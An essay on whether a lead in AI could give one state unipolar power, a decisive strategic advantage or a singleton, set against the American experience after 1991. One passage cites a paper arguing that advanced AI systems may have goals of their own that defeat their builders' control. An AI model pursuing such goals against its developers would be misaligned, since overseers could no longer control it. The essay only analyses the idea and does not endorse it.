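# Unipolar advantage and the fear of a rival's decisive technological lead

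## What polarity, a technological lead and decisive advantage mean

A state has a unipolar advantage when no other state equals it in overall power. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) believe that a large enough lead in AI could give one country this advantage, or the much greater power to dominate every other state permanently. Rivals who believe this have reason to fear such a lead, and perhaps to act before another country gains it.

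The idea became prominent in 2024. In an essay for the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz traces its spread mainly to *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former employee of the AI company OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic. Amodei writes of "robust military superiority" and Aschenbrenner of "decisive economic and military advantage". Mateusz treats both phrases as equivalent to "decisive strategic advantage", a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom coined, but the meanings differ somewhat, because a state can be militarily superior to all others and still be unable to make them do what it wants. Much of the disagreement about AI and world power is over whether such superiority would give a state that control.

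### Poles, hegemons and empires

Scholars of international politics call the most powerful states poles. A world with one pole is unipolar, a world with two is bipolar, and a world with several is multipolar. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) follows the theorist Kenneth Waltz in defining a pole as a state that commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way. A pole must also excel in every category: population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military strength and the competence of its institutions. A system is unipolar if one state's overall share clearly puts it in a class by itself. Since the test is relative, a state can become the sole pole without growing if its only peer collapses. According to the paper, scholars largely agree that the world had at least four poles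 before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. The columnist Charles Krauthammer called this last period the "unipolar moment".

An essay from the Cato Institute, a think tank in Washington, argues that a state can count as a pole without being roughly equal to the leader. Historians count Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan as poles, though neither ever equalled the strongest states of its day, because both could influence the calculations of the other leading countries and fight well against them. Under this looser test, a world can have several poles with one of them far ahead. People who agree on every figure about China and the United States can therefore still disagree about whether the world is unipolar. Their disagreement matters little to the argument about AI, which concerns a much larger gap than the current one between the two countries.

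More hangs on the difference between resources and influence. For Ikenberry and colleagues the word "unipolar" describes only who holds the material resources, and it leaves open who obeys whom. Mateusz offers the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as evidence that the two can come apart: the United States was by every measure stronger than its opponents and failed each time to get the political result it wanted. (Iraq is an arguable member of that list, because the invasion did remove the government it set out to remove.)

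The political scientist Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), distinguishes unipolarity from empire, hegemony and world government. A unipolar world still has many legally equal states, whereas an empire denies its subjects that equality. A unipolar world is also anarchic, in the technical sense that the strongest state cannot control all the others. If that state controlled the external behaviour of every other state, Monteiro would call it a hegemon and the system a hierarchy, though many writers use "hegemony" more loosely for any predominance. A world government would go further and place everyone under one public authority.

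Monteiro then sorts the remaining states into major powers, which can deter even the strongest state, and minor powers, which cannot. His major powers are the eight other countries with nuclear weapons, including North Korea. So unipolarity as scholars understand it is compatible with there being eight countries that the leader does not dare to attack outright. The claim that AI could let one state rule the rest is therefore much stronger than the claim that AI could make one state the sole great power.

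### Transformative AI, superintelligence and compute

Transformative AI is AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) uses this definition, which specifies the size of the change but not its speed. The paper points out that if such AI spread gradually from one economy to another, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the state that led its development would not necessarily gain a decisive military advantage.

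Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) prefer the broader term "powerful AI" for systems that outperform humans at most or all such tasks, and say that "superintelligence" usually suggests the upper end of that range. Many people who expect superintelligence think it will come from an intelligence explosion, a period of very fast progress in which AI systems do the research that improves AI.

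Compute is the computing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers need to train and run AI systems. A country with more compute can improve its AI by training larger systems, or run more copies of the systems it has.

### Three ways to measure a lead

People who say that one country is "a year ahead" in AI are measuring its lead in time. One can also measure a lead in capability (what the leader's systems can do that the follower's cannot) or in usable power (what the leader can make other states do or prevent them from doing). A lead can be large by one of these measures and small by another.

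Take two invented countries, Arvenia and Belmark. Arvenia's laboratories reach every milestone nine months before Belmark's. What those nine months are worth in capability depends on how fast the field is moving. Suppose that capability, counted as the amount of research work a country's best system gets through in a day, doubles every $D$ months in both countries. With a time lead of $L$ months, Arvenia's system outperforms Belmark's by a factor of

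$$2^{L/D}.$$

A nine-month lead makes the leader about 1.7 times as capable as its rival ($2^{0.75}$) if capability doubles once a year, and 64 times as capable ($2^{6}$) if it doubles every month and a half.

This arithmetic shows how two seemingly opposed claims can both be true. Aschenbrenner writes that a lead of mere months could be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that there is no threshold at which arriving a week before China automatically gives the United States supremacy, because supremacy depends on the gap in capabilities. Aschenbrenner assumes a very short doubling time, so a short lead in time would be a wide lead in capability.

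Suppose Arvenia's best system runs in a few companies' data centres, and its armed forces mostly use it to draft memos. Belmark has built its older, weaker system into drone factories, air defences and submarine tracking. Arvenia is ahead in time and capability but behind in usable power. Something like this could happen without any failure of strategy. Katja Grace (2014) notes in *Superintelligence 7* that AI systems might together be far more capable than the rest of humanity and still give nobody a strategic advantage, because different parties across society control different copies.

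Usable power has several parts. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, examines AI's effects on deterrence and the projection of force, on the resources that support national power, and on a state's ability to understand its surroundings and adapt to them. A state may gain on one of these and lose on another. If Belmark has nuclear missiles that would survive a first attack, even a wide lead on all three may not let Arvenia dictate terms. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that nuclear deterrence is a key check on what even technologically very powerful states can impose on weaker ones.

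### From a temporary lead to a singleton

A lead can result in several different conditions, which writers often fail to distinguish. The table orders them by how much power they leave to other states.

| Outcome | Definition | What rivals can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary lead | One state is ahead in time, capability or usable power, and others can close the gap | Catch up |
| First-mover advantage | A benefit that a state gains by being first and keeps after others have the technology too | Match the technology, though not the gains from having had it early |
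| Unipolarity | One state's overall share of capabilities puts it in a class by itself | Run their own affairs; major powers can deter the leader |
| Decisive strategic advantage | One state can secure the outcomes it wants against all rivals and keep that position | Nothing that changes the result |
| Singleton | One decision-making agency at the highest level can prevent any threat to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain | Nothing, since no independent rival remains at that level |

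First-mover advantage includes customers who stay with the first supplier, technical standards that others have to follow, and allies who signed up early. This advantage can be permanent even when it is small. An economic head start may also reinforce itself. If it grows until followers cannot catch up, the leader has a decisive economic advantage, which need not bring military dominance.

A state can be more dominant than unipolarity requires without having a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can project power widely and subdue its adversaries while nuclear deterrence still holds, from a "strategic monopoly", which upends the nuclear balance and leaves the fate of rivals up to the monopolist. Subnuclear dominance is an extreme kind of unipolarity, whereas a strategic monopoly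 is equivalent to a decisive strategic advantage, at least while it lasts.

The last row of the table comes from *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom 2005). Bostrom borrowed the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with one member, to describe a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent internal and external threats to its existence and supremacy, and to exert effective control over major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that enforces a few background rules and otherwise stays out of sight, or even a moral code that everybody follows and helps to enforce. World government is thus only one type of singleton, and a government that ruled the whole Earth would not be a singleton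 if independent space colonies lay within reach.

Each condition in the table can occur without the one before it and need not lead to the next. A singleton could come about by treaty or by a slow convergence of values, without any state ever having been far ahead. A state might also hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it. Grace, summarising the relevant chapter of Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014), therefore separates the question of whether a project will attain a decisive strategic advantage from the question of whether it will then use that advantage to form a singleton. Patell and Guest's proposals for American restraint depend on the same distinction.

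### Two definitions of decisive strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other superiority large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". Patell and Guest take their definition from a manuscript by Coates, which they cite as forthcoming. Under that definition, the holder can secure its preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and "sustain that position indefinitely".

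The obvious difference is that the newer definition requires the advantage to be permanent, while Bostrom's wording sets no minimum period. Others had already read permanence into the term. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a lead that its holder can maintain indefinitely or even increase. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, an effective altruism website, keeps Bostrom's phrase about world domination but suggests that domination may require safety from future as well as present attacks. The entry adds that whether a technology gives such an advantage depends on the period, since one that would have enabled world conquest in the year 1000 might be of little use today.

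The newer definition is weaker in one respect. "Complete world domination" is a fixed and very high bar, but whether a state can secure its "preferred outcomes" depends on what it prefers. A state that wanted only to be safe from invasion and to trade on good terms could secure all its preferred outcomes without dominating anyone. Patell and Guest clearly mean something more threatening, since they discuss an advantage that would let the United States end another country's existence as a state. To capture that, the definition needs to add that the holder could secure its preferred outcomes even when they are very bad for everyone else.

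The definition of decisive strategic advantage affects how likely the scenario looks. According to Patell and Guest, Coates concludes that sole possession of powerful AI would probably not yield such an advantage, because too many demanding technical conditions would have to hold. Someone whose definition doesn't require the advantage to be permanent could accept all of Coates's reasoning about the technology and still put the probability higher.

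### Victory at a ruinous price, and dominance for a year

Suppose a state could defeat any rival but would lose thirty of its own cities in the process. It may well have a decisive strategic advantage by the letter of Bostrom's definition, which requires advantages sufficient for domination and sets no limit on losses. Patell and Guest would exclude it because they hold that a decisive strategic advantage requires bringing the expected harm from retaliation below "unacceptably disastrous levels". Mateusz likewise classes an advantage as non-decisive in a milder case, in which the United States could win a war against the whole BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China, South Africa and others) but would suffer sizable losses.

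It seems right to exclude a state that could defeat its rivals only by suffering unacceptable losses. A rival that knows its defeat would do the stronger state that much damage can refuse most demands, because it can expect the stronger state to back down, and the stronger state then does not secure the outcomes it wants. But the exclusion has an awkward consequence, because governments differ in the losses they will accept. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the United States was prepared to risk nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and suggests that states might run that risk again rather than let a rival gain a decisive advantage. A government that did not mind losing thirty cities would have a decisive strategic advantage with the same weapons that give a normal government none. Whether a state has such an advantage therefore depends partly on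 its leaders, so its rivals have to guess whether it has one.

The ruinous victor also fits badly into Monteiro's scheme, which counts a state as a major power only if it has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war. The states facing the ruinous victor have no such chance, but they still deter it. The ability to avoid defeat is separate from the ability to make victory not worth having, and nuclear weapons provide the second far more easily than the first.

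A state might be able to impose its will on everyone without unacceptable losses, but only for a year, after which its rivals would have the same technology. Under Bostrom's definition, this is a decisive strategic advantage if a year is long enough to achieve complete domination. Under the stricter definition, it is one only if the state can use the year to make its position permanent. Bostrom's 2005 note describes how this could happen. An agency with a decisive lead could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, especially in the technologies that matter most for its security. It might wreck their data centres or take control of the supply of chips. Unless the state can do something like this, its lead is temporary, however large. A state that could have made its position permanent but chose not to did have a decisive strategic advantage, which it allowed to lapse.

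Patell and Guest do not keep strictly to their own definition, which includes the word "indefinitely", when they discuss adversaries who expect to catch up or find strengths elsewhere, and who therefore believe an American decisive strategic advantage would be only temporary. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* reports that some analysts think espionage could also make any such advantage short-lived. Patell and Guest conclude that, if the advantage were temporary, American promises of good behaviour would need to hold only until the strategic situation changed. That would reassure a rival that expected to be left alone for the twelve months, but it would do much less for one that expected an attack in the third month.

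## The American unipolar moment after 1991

No modern state has been further ahead of all others than the United States was after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The years that followed are the best available evidence of what a state gains from having no equal.

The name for this period predates it. Krauthammer (1990) adapted *The Unipolar Moment* from a lecture he had given in September 1990, a few weeks after Iraq invaded Kuwait. Observers then commonly expected power to spread to Japan, Germany or a united Europe, China and a shrunken Soviet Union. Krauthammer thought this confused wealth with power, since Germany and Japan were rich but had kept a low profile since the Gulf crisis began. He argued that only the United States had the military, diplomatic, political and economic means to be "a decisive player in any conflict" it chose to enter, anywhere in the world. This claim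 concerns American reach and freedom of choice, and does not predict how those conflicts would turn out.

Krauthammer also expected the unipolar position to end. Great powers equal to the United States would appear in "perhaps another generation or so". The moment might last three or four decades, or only one if Americans ran their economy into the ground. He did not think foreign commitments would end it, because defence took only 5.4 per cent of national product in 1990, little more than half the share under President Kennedy. The American share of world product (22 to 26 per cent) was also about where it had been for most of the century.

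Twelve years later, in *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) wrote that his forecast of thirty or forty years of unipolarity had seemed bold at the time but now looked modest, and that the moment had become an era. *American Ascendancy*, published in The National Interest in the late 1990s, was more confident than his first forecast and predicted at least another four decades. Krauthammer's original forecast, made in 1990, put the end of unipolarity between 2020 and 2030, and it has held up rather better than the later, more confident ones.

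### Why no coalition formed against the leader

Those who expected the unipolar moment to be short relied on balance-of-power realism, which holds that states resist any country that becomes too strong, by arming themselves or by allying with one another. On this basis, Layne predicted in *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) that new great powers would rise and that the world would be multipolar again between 2000 and 2010.

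In *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), Waltz called unipolarity the least durable international arrangement, for two reasons. Dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad. Weaker states also try to restore a balance because they worry about what a dominant power will do later, even if it behaves with restraint now. He cited the reactions to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler. Waltz declined to give a date because he thought the theory could show that a balance would return but not when. This makes the theory hard to refute and of little use to a government that wants to know how long its advantage will last.

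Wohlforth (1999), by contrast, argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* that unipolarity was both durable and peaceful, and that the main threat to it was American withdrawal. His main argument was that once the strongest state has a large enough share of the world's power, the burden of opposing it is so great that no other state tries. Without a contest for first place, the rivalry that had caused the worst earlier wars would disappear.

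Brooks and Wohlforth (2002), in *American Primacy in Perspective*, argued that the historical pattern need not repeat itself. Napoleon and the Habsburgs sat in the middle of Europe and were good at seizing land, the kind of power that most frightens neighbours, whereas the United States has oceans on two sides. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are close to one another, so any of them that armed heavily enough to match the United States would first alarm its neighbours. The United States was also both big and rich, while each possible challenger was only one or the other. Coalitions had stopped states from becoming dominant before, but no group of subordinate states had toppled one that already was.

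These are the figures that Brooks and Wohlforth used, together with later ones from Monteiro.

| Measure | American position | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Defence budget planned for 2003 | More than the next 15 to 20 spenders combined, at 3.5 per cent of GDP | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| Military research and development, 2002 | Three times the next six powers combined | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| All research and development, late 1990s | Nearly equal to the next seven richest countries combined | Brooks and Wohlforth |
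| Size of economy, 2002 | Twice that of Japan, then second | Brooks and Wohlforth |
| Defence spending, about 2010 | Close to half the world total | Monteiro |
| Ocean-going navy, about 2010 | Superior to all others combined | Monteiro |
| Defence research and development, about 2010 | 80 per cent of China's entire defence spending | Monteiro |

The United States led in all of these at once, which is historically unusual. Britain at its height had the leading navy and commerce, but France and Russia had bigger armies and military budgets. Monteiro does not count even 1945 to 1949 as unipolar, though only the United States had atomic bombs then, because the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

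In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited* (2006), four years before his deadline, Layne wrote that his and Waltz's predictions "were wrong". Second-rank powers had reasons to align with the leader as well as to oppose it, and the plausible challengers had serious troubles at home. He and Waltz had also failed to see that balancing against a state that is already dominant is harder than stopping one that is still rising. But he kept the theory, suggesting that China was closing the economic and technological gap first so that it could compete militarily later. He also suggested that some American allies were building up their forces to become more independent of Washington, not because they feared attack.

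Wohlforth clearly had the better argument for the first fifteen or twenty years. But he also wrote that no state was likely to match the United States in *any* of the underlying elements of power for many decades. That prediction has not held up, because China now manufactures more than the United States and its navy has more ships.

### Precision weapons and the 1991 Gulf War

The technological part of the American lead began as a response to Soviet military strength in the 1970s. The Soviet Union and its allies had far more tanks in Europe than NATO did, and the Soviet nuclear arsenal had grown so large that an American threat to answer tanks with nuclear weapons was hard to believe. Harold Brown, the defence secretary from 1977, and William Perry, who ran research and engineering at the Pentagon, put money into sensors, guided weapons and aircraft that radar could barely detect, rather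 than matching the tanks one for one. They wanted forces that could see the important targets on a battlefield, hit them and destroy them.

Laser-guided bombs had already shown some of this in Vietnam in 1972, when they brought down a bridge at Thanh Hoa that had survived hundreds of earlier sorties. In 1978 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, started Assault Breaker, a more ambitious programme that joined the parts into one system. An airborne radar would find tank columns far behind the front. A ground station would pass their position to a missile, which would release small bombs that each homed in on a vehicle. In a test in 1982, five of these bombs hit five stationary tanks. The Pentagon never fielded the whole system, but the radar work led to the JSTARS surveillance aircraft, two prototypes of which flew over Iraq in 1991.

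Soviet military writers called the combination of sensors, computers and long-range weapons a "reconnaissance-strike complex". Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the Soviet General Staff from 1977 to 1984, told the army newspaper *Krasnaya Zvezda* in May 1984 that such weapons could make conventional forces at least ten times as destructive and bring their effect close to that of weapons of mass destruction. The American journalist Leslie Gelb later reported that Ogarkov had told him in 1983 that American children played with computers while the Soviet defence ministry did not have one in every office. Ogarkov also said that the Soviet Union could not catch up in modern arms without an economic revolution, and wondered whether that was possible without a political one. The Soviet leadership removed him as chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

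Ogarkov worried less about any one weapon than about the industry behind it. The Soviet economy could not turn out cheap electronics by the million, and that capacity is much harder to steal than the design of a guided bomb.

The Gulf War seemed to prove him right. Iraq had a large army, much of it with Soviet equipment. The American-led coalition bombed it for more than five weeks and then beat it on the ground in four days. About 240 of the roughly 795,000 coalition troops died in action, fewer than one in 3,000. American crews with thermal sights could see Iraqi tanks through darkness and smoke before the Iraqis could see them, and aircraft destroyed dug-in tanks one at a time with laser-guided bombs.

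Only about 8 per cent of the munitions that coalition aircraft dropped in the 1991 Gulf War were guided. Television footage of bombs flying down ventilation shafts showed a small part of an air war fought mostly with the same kind of unguided bombs as earlier wars. Either a few precise weapons contributed heavily to the coalition's victory, or something besides precision explains it.

Stephen Biddle argued for the second reading in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). He thought technology produced such lopsided losses only because the Iraqis made mistakes that the Americans could exploit with it. His main evidence was the battle of 73 Easting, in which American cavalry destroyed much of a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. The Iraqis had failed to post proper lookouts, so the attack surprised them. Many had piled sand in front of their vehicles instead of digging them in below ground level,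 and the piles showed the Americans where to aim without stopping the shells. In Biddle's computer simulation of the battle, American losses rose steeply when the Iraqis avoided these errors, even though the Americans kept all their equipment. American losses also rose when the Iraqis kept making the errors but the Americans lost their technical advantages. Biddle concluded that skill and technology increased each other's effect, and that neither alone was enough to produce such lopsided losses.

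The replies appeared in *International Security* the next year. Thomas Keaney, who had worked on the US Air Force's official survey of the air war, objected that one cannot separate the ground fighting from the preceding bombing. He argued that soldiers who have spent weeks under air attack, with poor supplies and comrades deserting, will post worse lookouts, so part of what Biddle called lack of skill was a product of the technology. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts doubted that a simulation of one tank battle could reveal much about future wars, which long-range weapons might decide before any tanks met.

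Keaney's point has some force, but it does not refute Biddle's, because many Iraqi armoured units survived the bombing, held their positions and returned fire. Krauthammer saw the 2001 campaign in Afghanistan as a display of almost unlimited power, in which the United States destroyed a hardened regime within weeks, from 7,000 miles away and with only a handful of losses. But Biddle found that at Shah-i-Kot in March 2002, American surveillance had spotted fewer than half of al-Qaeda's positions before troops encountered them. The defenders had almost no advanced technology, but they had learned to hide. A technological lead is most useful against an enemy who has not adapted to it, and any enemy has a strong incentive to adapt.

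### What military reach did not buy

Barry Posen described the resulting position in *Command of the Commons* (2003). The United States commanded the open sea, space, and the air above about 15,000 feet, meaning it could use them freely and stop anyone else from using them. This let it move an army to almost any coast in the world. Its advantage shrank in what Posen called the contested zone, which included shallow coastal waters, the air within range of cheap guns and shoulder-fired missiles, and above all cities, mountains and jungles, where local fighters know the ground and care more about the outcome.

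The Iraq war that began in 2003 showed both the strength and the limits of American military technology. About two thirds of the munitions American and British aircraft used in the invasion were guided, compared with 8 per cent in 1991, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. Fewer than 150 American troops died before President Bush declared major combat over, but more than 4,000 died in the eight years that followed. The technology was far better than in 1991 but the political result was far worse, largely because the aim had changed. Command of the air is almost ideal for driving an army out of Kuwait, but not for setting up a friendly government in a divided country. In Afghanistan, the government that the United States had supported for twenty years collapsed in August 2021, and the Taliban returned to power.

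The period was not peaceful either. Monteiro counted four interstate wars involving American forces (Kuwait, Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq) and found that the United States was at war in thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989. These two decades made up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. The National Interest's *Can China Rise Peacefully?* counts six wars because it includes Bosnia and Libya.

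In *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014), Monteiro offered an explanation for why a sole great power might repeatedly fight small states. In a bipolar world, a small state that falls out with one great power can look to the other for protection. In a unipolar world it has no other protector, so it must give in or make itself too dangerous to attack, and nuclear weapons are the surest way to do that. Expecting the small state to seek them, the leader has a motive to strike first. The argument is compatible with Wohlforth's claim that the great powers would not fight each other. Monteiro added that the outcome depends on the leader's strategy. If it defends the existing order or tries to change it in its own favour, it will get into such wars itself. If it withdraws, other states will fight one another. He noted that the United States had never tried withdrawal, so that part of the theory remained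 untested.

North Korea fits the account well. In 1990 Krauthammer had listed it, along with Iraq and Libya, among the small states that might soon threaten the world with weapons of mass destruction, since missiles and nuclear devices "can be bought at market" and make up for a small economy. The United States invaded Iraq, which turned out to have no such weapons, while North Korea went on to test a nuclear device in October 2006. American military power had not changed between the two cases, but using it against North Korea was riskier because North Korea could have shelled Seoul with ordinary artillery even before it had a bomb. The bomb then made this very poor country one of the major powers, as Monteiro defines them.

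Layne, though a critic of American strategy, warned against concluding that primacy was worth little. The United States could not suppress the insurgency in Iraq or make North Korea and Iran give up their nuclear programmes, he wrote in 2006, but it got "most of what it wants an awful lot of the time". It could also choose its partners. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the Gulf War as the first open use of unilateral American power, partly disguised by the coalition. That may understate the allies' role. Krauthammer himself described American cabinet secretaries "rattling tin cups" around the world to pay for the deployment. The allies did pay, and no major state came to Iraq's defence.

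China's rise limited the American advantage in a different way. A draft Pentagon planning document that leaked in March 1992 proposed to discourage potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger role. Later drafts dropped the wording, though Layne thinks it reflected official policy. If so, the policy failed with China, the most important case. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth noted that half of China's workers were in farming, that most of its weapons were decades old, and that its own intelligence agency expected it to have between a third and a half of American capabilities by 2020. In 2020 China's economy was about 70 per cent as large as the American one at market exchange rates.

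In 2006 the United States produced 28 per cent of world output and China 6 per cent, a gap that made the American position look safe. *Empire Falls* (Pape 2009) argued that for a strategy meant to last decades, the trend in relative power matters more than the gap at any one time. The shift was even harder to see in military budgets. *Can the U.S. Afford Global Military Supremacy?* (Steil and Walker) found that the American share of world military spending rose in the two decades after 1990, to over 40 per cent and seven times China's. Military superiority did not help the United States prevent China's growth, which came from factories and trade, much of it with the United States itself. Bombing a nuclear-armed trading partner to slow its growth was never a serious option.

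### Where scholars place the world now

Scholars still disagree about whether the unipolar moment is over. *The Myth of Multipolarity* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2023) argues that the United States has become less dominant but remains safely above China, and that the world is neither bipolar nor multipolar. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth had invited readers to pick any measure of power they liked, but by 2023 they accepted that this no longer worked and that one had to choose the right measures. They also pointed out that serious balancing against the strongest state, the usual sign of a multipolar world, was still mostly missing.

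Lind (2024) judges China against the characteristics of past great powers. China comfortably meets this standard, which is close to the looser test in the Cato Institute essay, so she concludes that the world is bipolar again.

The same disagreement continued in 2025. In *Command of Commerce*, Brooks and Ben Vagle argued that output figures overstate China's strength, because so much of its manufacturing depends on firms and technology from the United States and its allies. They thought a complete break in trade would hurt China far more than the United States. Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi, who had both worked on China policy in the Biden administration, warned in *Underestimating China* that China already had about twice the manufacturing capacity of the United States, which could match it only together with its allies. These claims are compatible, and which matters more depends on the kind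 of conflict. Control of technology and finance would matter most in a trade war, while the capacity to replace lost ships and missiles would matter more in a long war at sea.

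## The argument that the first state with transformative AI would dominate

The American lead after 1991 was not enough to make North Korea disarm or to keep a friendly government in power in Kabul. Anyone who thinks a lead in AI would bring control over other states has to explain why that lead would be different. The usual explanation has four premises, though few people who rely on it state all four.

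1. A short head start in AI grows into a large and lasting gap.
2. The gap converts into economic and military power.
3. The leader can and will exploit that power before its rivals recover.
4. Nuclear arsenals would not stop it.

Therefore the first state with transformative AI could dominate all the others.

Someone who gives each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 24 per cent ($0.7^4$). They can therefore find every step likely and the conclusion unlikely, but still fear it, because 24 per cent is a very high chance of losing national independence.

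The premises can partly substitute for one another. For example, a very strong form of premise 3 makes up for a weak form of premise 1, because the gap would not have to last for years if the leader could disarm everyone in a month.

The argument also assumes that the leading state controls its own AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that advanced AI systems will probably have goals of their own, in which case using them to gain a decisive strategic advantage "may be a fundamentally flawed strategy". The paper adds that the danger may depend on what the advantage would consist of, since a project aimed at one specific military capability might be much safer than one that built superintelligence first and looked for a use afterwards.

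### Who holds which premise

Amodei stated the first premise in terms of poles in a January 2025 essay about the Chinese company DeepSeek. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could get the chips, he thought, the world would be bipolar. Otherwise only the United States and its allies would have such systems, and the world would be unipolar for at least a while. Political scientists count poles by overall power, but Amodei was counting who had one technology. He was not sure the unipolar world would last, but he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI can help build better AI.

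Amodei thought that in a bipolar world where both countries had equally good AI, China could put more talent and money into military uses, and its larger industrial base might then give it a commanding lead. If industrial capacity could decide the outcome when AI was equal, it would presumably still matter when one country's AI was slightly better.

The emphasis on chips has stayed the same since. Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could build models at or near the frontier, and that whether the Chinese company kept up depended on how many chips it could get. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that in a January 2026 essay he called China the country most likely to overtake the United States in AI. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying in the same essay that China was several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. Chhabra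 (2025), testifying for Anthropic, told the Senate that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published in May 2026, describes how an early lead could grow. More compute lets a company run more experiments, which lead to better algorithms, and AI systems then use the compute and algorithms to help build their successors. Anthropic estimated that the American lead was "at least several months" and thought tighter controls could lengthen it to between 12 and 24 months by 2028.

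*Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024) makes the most detailed case for the second premise. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military invention into less than a decade, a change comparable to going from horses and trenches to stealth aircraft. A lead of one to three years could then be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991, which he puts at 20 to 30 years of military technology.

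The numbers are roughly consistent. If a century of invention takes a decade, each calendar year brings ten years of invention, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. But in 1991 the coalition had already built its guided bombs and thermal sights and trained people to use them. A state whose designs are 20 years ahead still has to manufacture them. Aschenbrenner's answer is that robots will build more robots, until the leader has billions of drones and millions of missile interceptors. For this to happen within a two-year lead, the leader would have to solve robotics very near the start.

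Aschenbrenner's best-known claim, that a lead of mere months could be decisive, depends on the very short doubling time of a rapid intelligence explosion. It doesn't follow from the comparison with Iraq, because at ten years of invention per year, a three-month lead amounts to two and a half years of military technology, a gap armies routinely live with. He suggests that, before anyone had built much, the first superintelligent systems could shut down a rival's armed forces by hacking, threaten its leaders with small drones or design new biological weapons. Since only hacking needs no manufacturing, his case for a decisive lead of months relies heavily on cyber operations.

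*Superintelligence Strategy* draws the comparison with the widest gap between the two sides. It likens the only state with superintelligence to the conquistadors who faced the Aztecs, because superintelligence would speed up all later military innovation, not just supply one new weapon. The actual conquest is a less clear precedent. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 men who had steel, guns and horses. The Aztecs drove him out of their capital in the summer of 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. He took the city in August 1521 with the help of tens of thousands of local allies, after smallpox had killed much of its population. Technology let a tiny force survive long enough to find allies, but it did not win the war alone. The Aztecs also had no way to hurt Spain, while the rivals of a leading AI power would probably have nuclear weapons.

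The same writers disagree on the third premise. Aschenbrenner thinks a dictator with superintelligence could impose his will on other countries, and that anyone with such power would find it hard to resist using it. He also wants the United States to use its own lead, if necessary, to enforce a ban on rival projects. The United States would share the peaceful benefits with countries that give up their projects and would promise not to attack them. *Superintelligence Strategy* accepts that a state with a monopoly could reshape world affairs on its own terms, but predicts that rivals would sabotage its AI projects before it got that far.

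Aschenbrenner is the most confident of the three about the fourth premise. He thinks superintelligence could probably find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival used them. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as a possibility, and Amodei wrote in January 2026 that he was not sure nuclear deterrence would hold against such AI. So only Aschenbrenner comes close to asserting the whole argument.

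Some advocates of this argument stand to gain from it. Lawfare noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on his thesis. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies whose access to chips it wants the government to restrict. Its estimates of the gap therefore come from an interested party, though having an interest doesn't make either Anthropic or Aschenbrenner wrong.

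### How the argument limits a slowdown

By September 2026 the argument had put Amodei in an awkward position. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build the next generation. He asked developers to keep training models, but more slowly, so that safety research could keep up. He proposed that each company admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits, and that democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

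The essay's section on China sets a limit to this. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei thinks companies in democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects. Amodei agrees with the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. It would put projects tied to the Communist Party "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. His argument goes from premise 1 to premise 3 in a single sentence.

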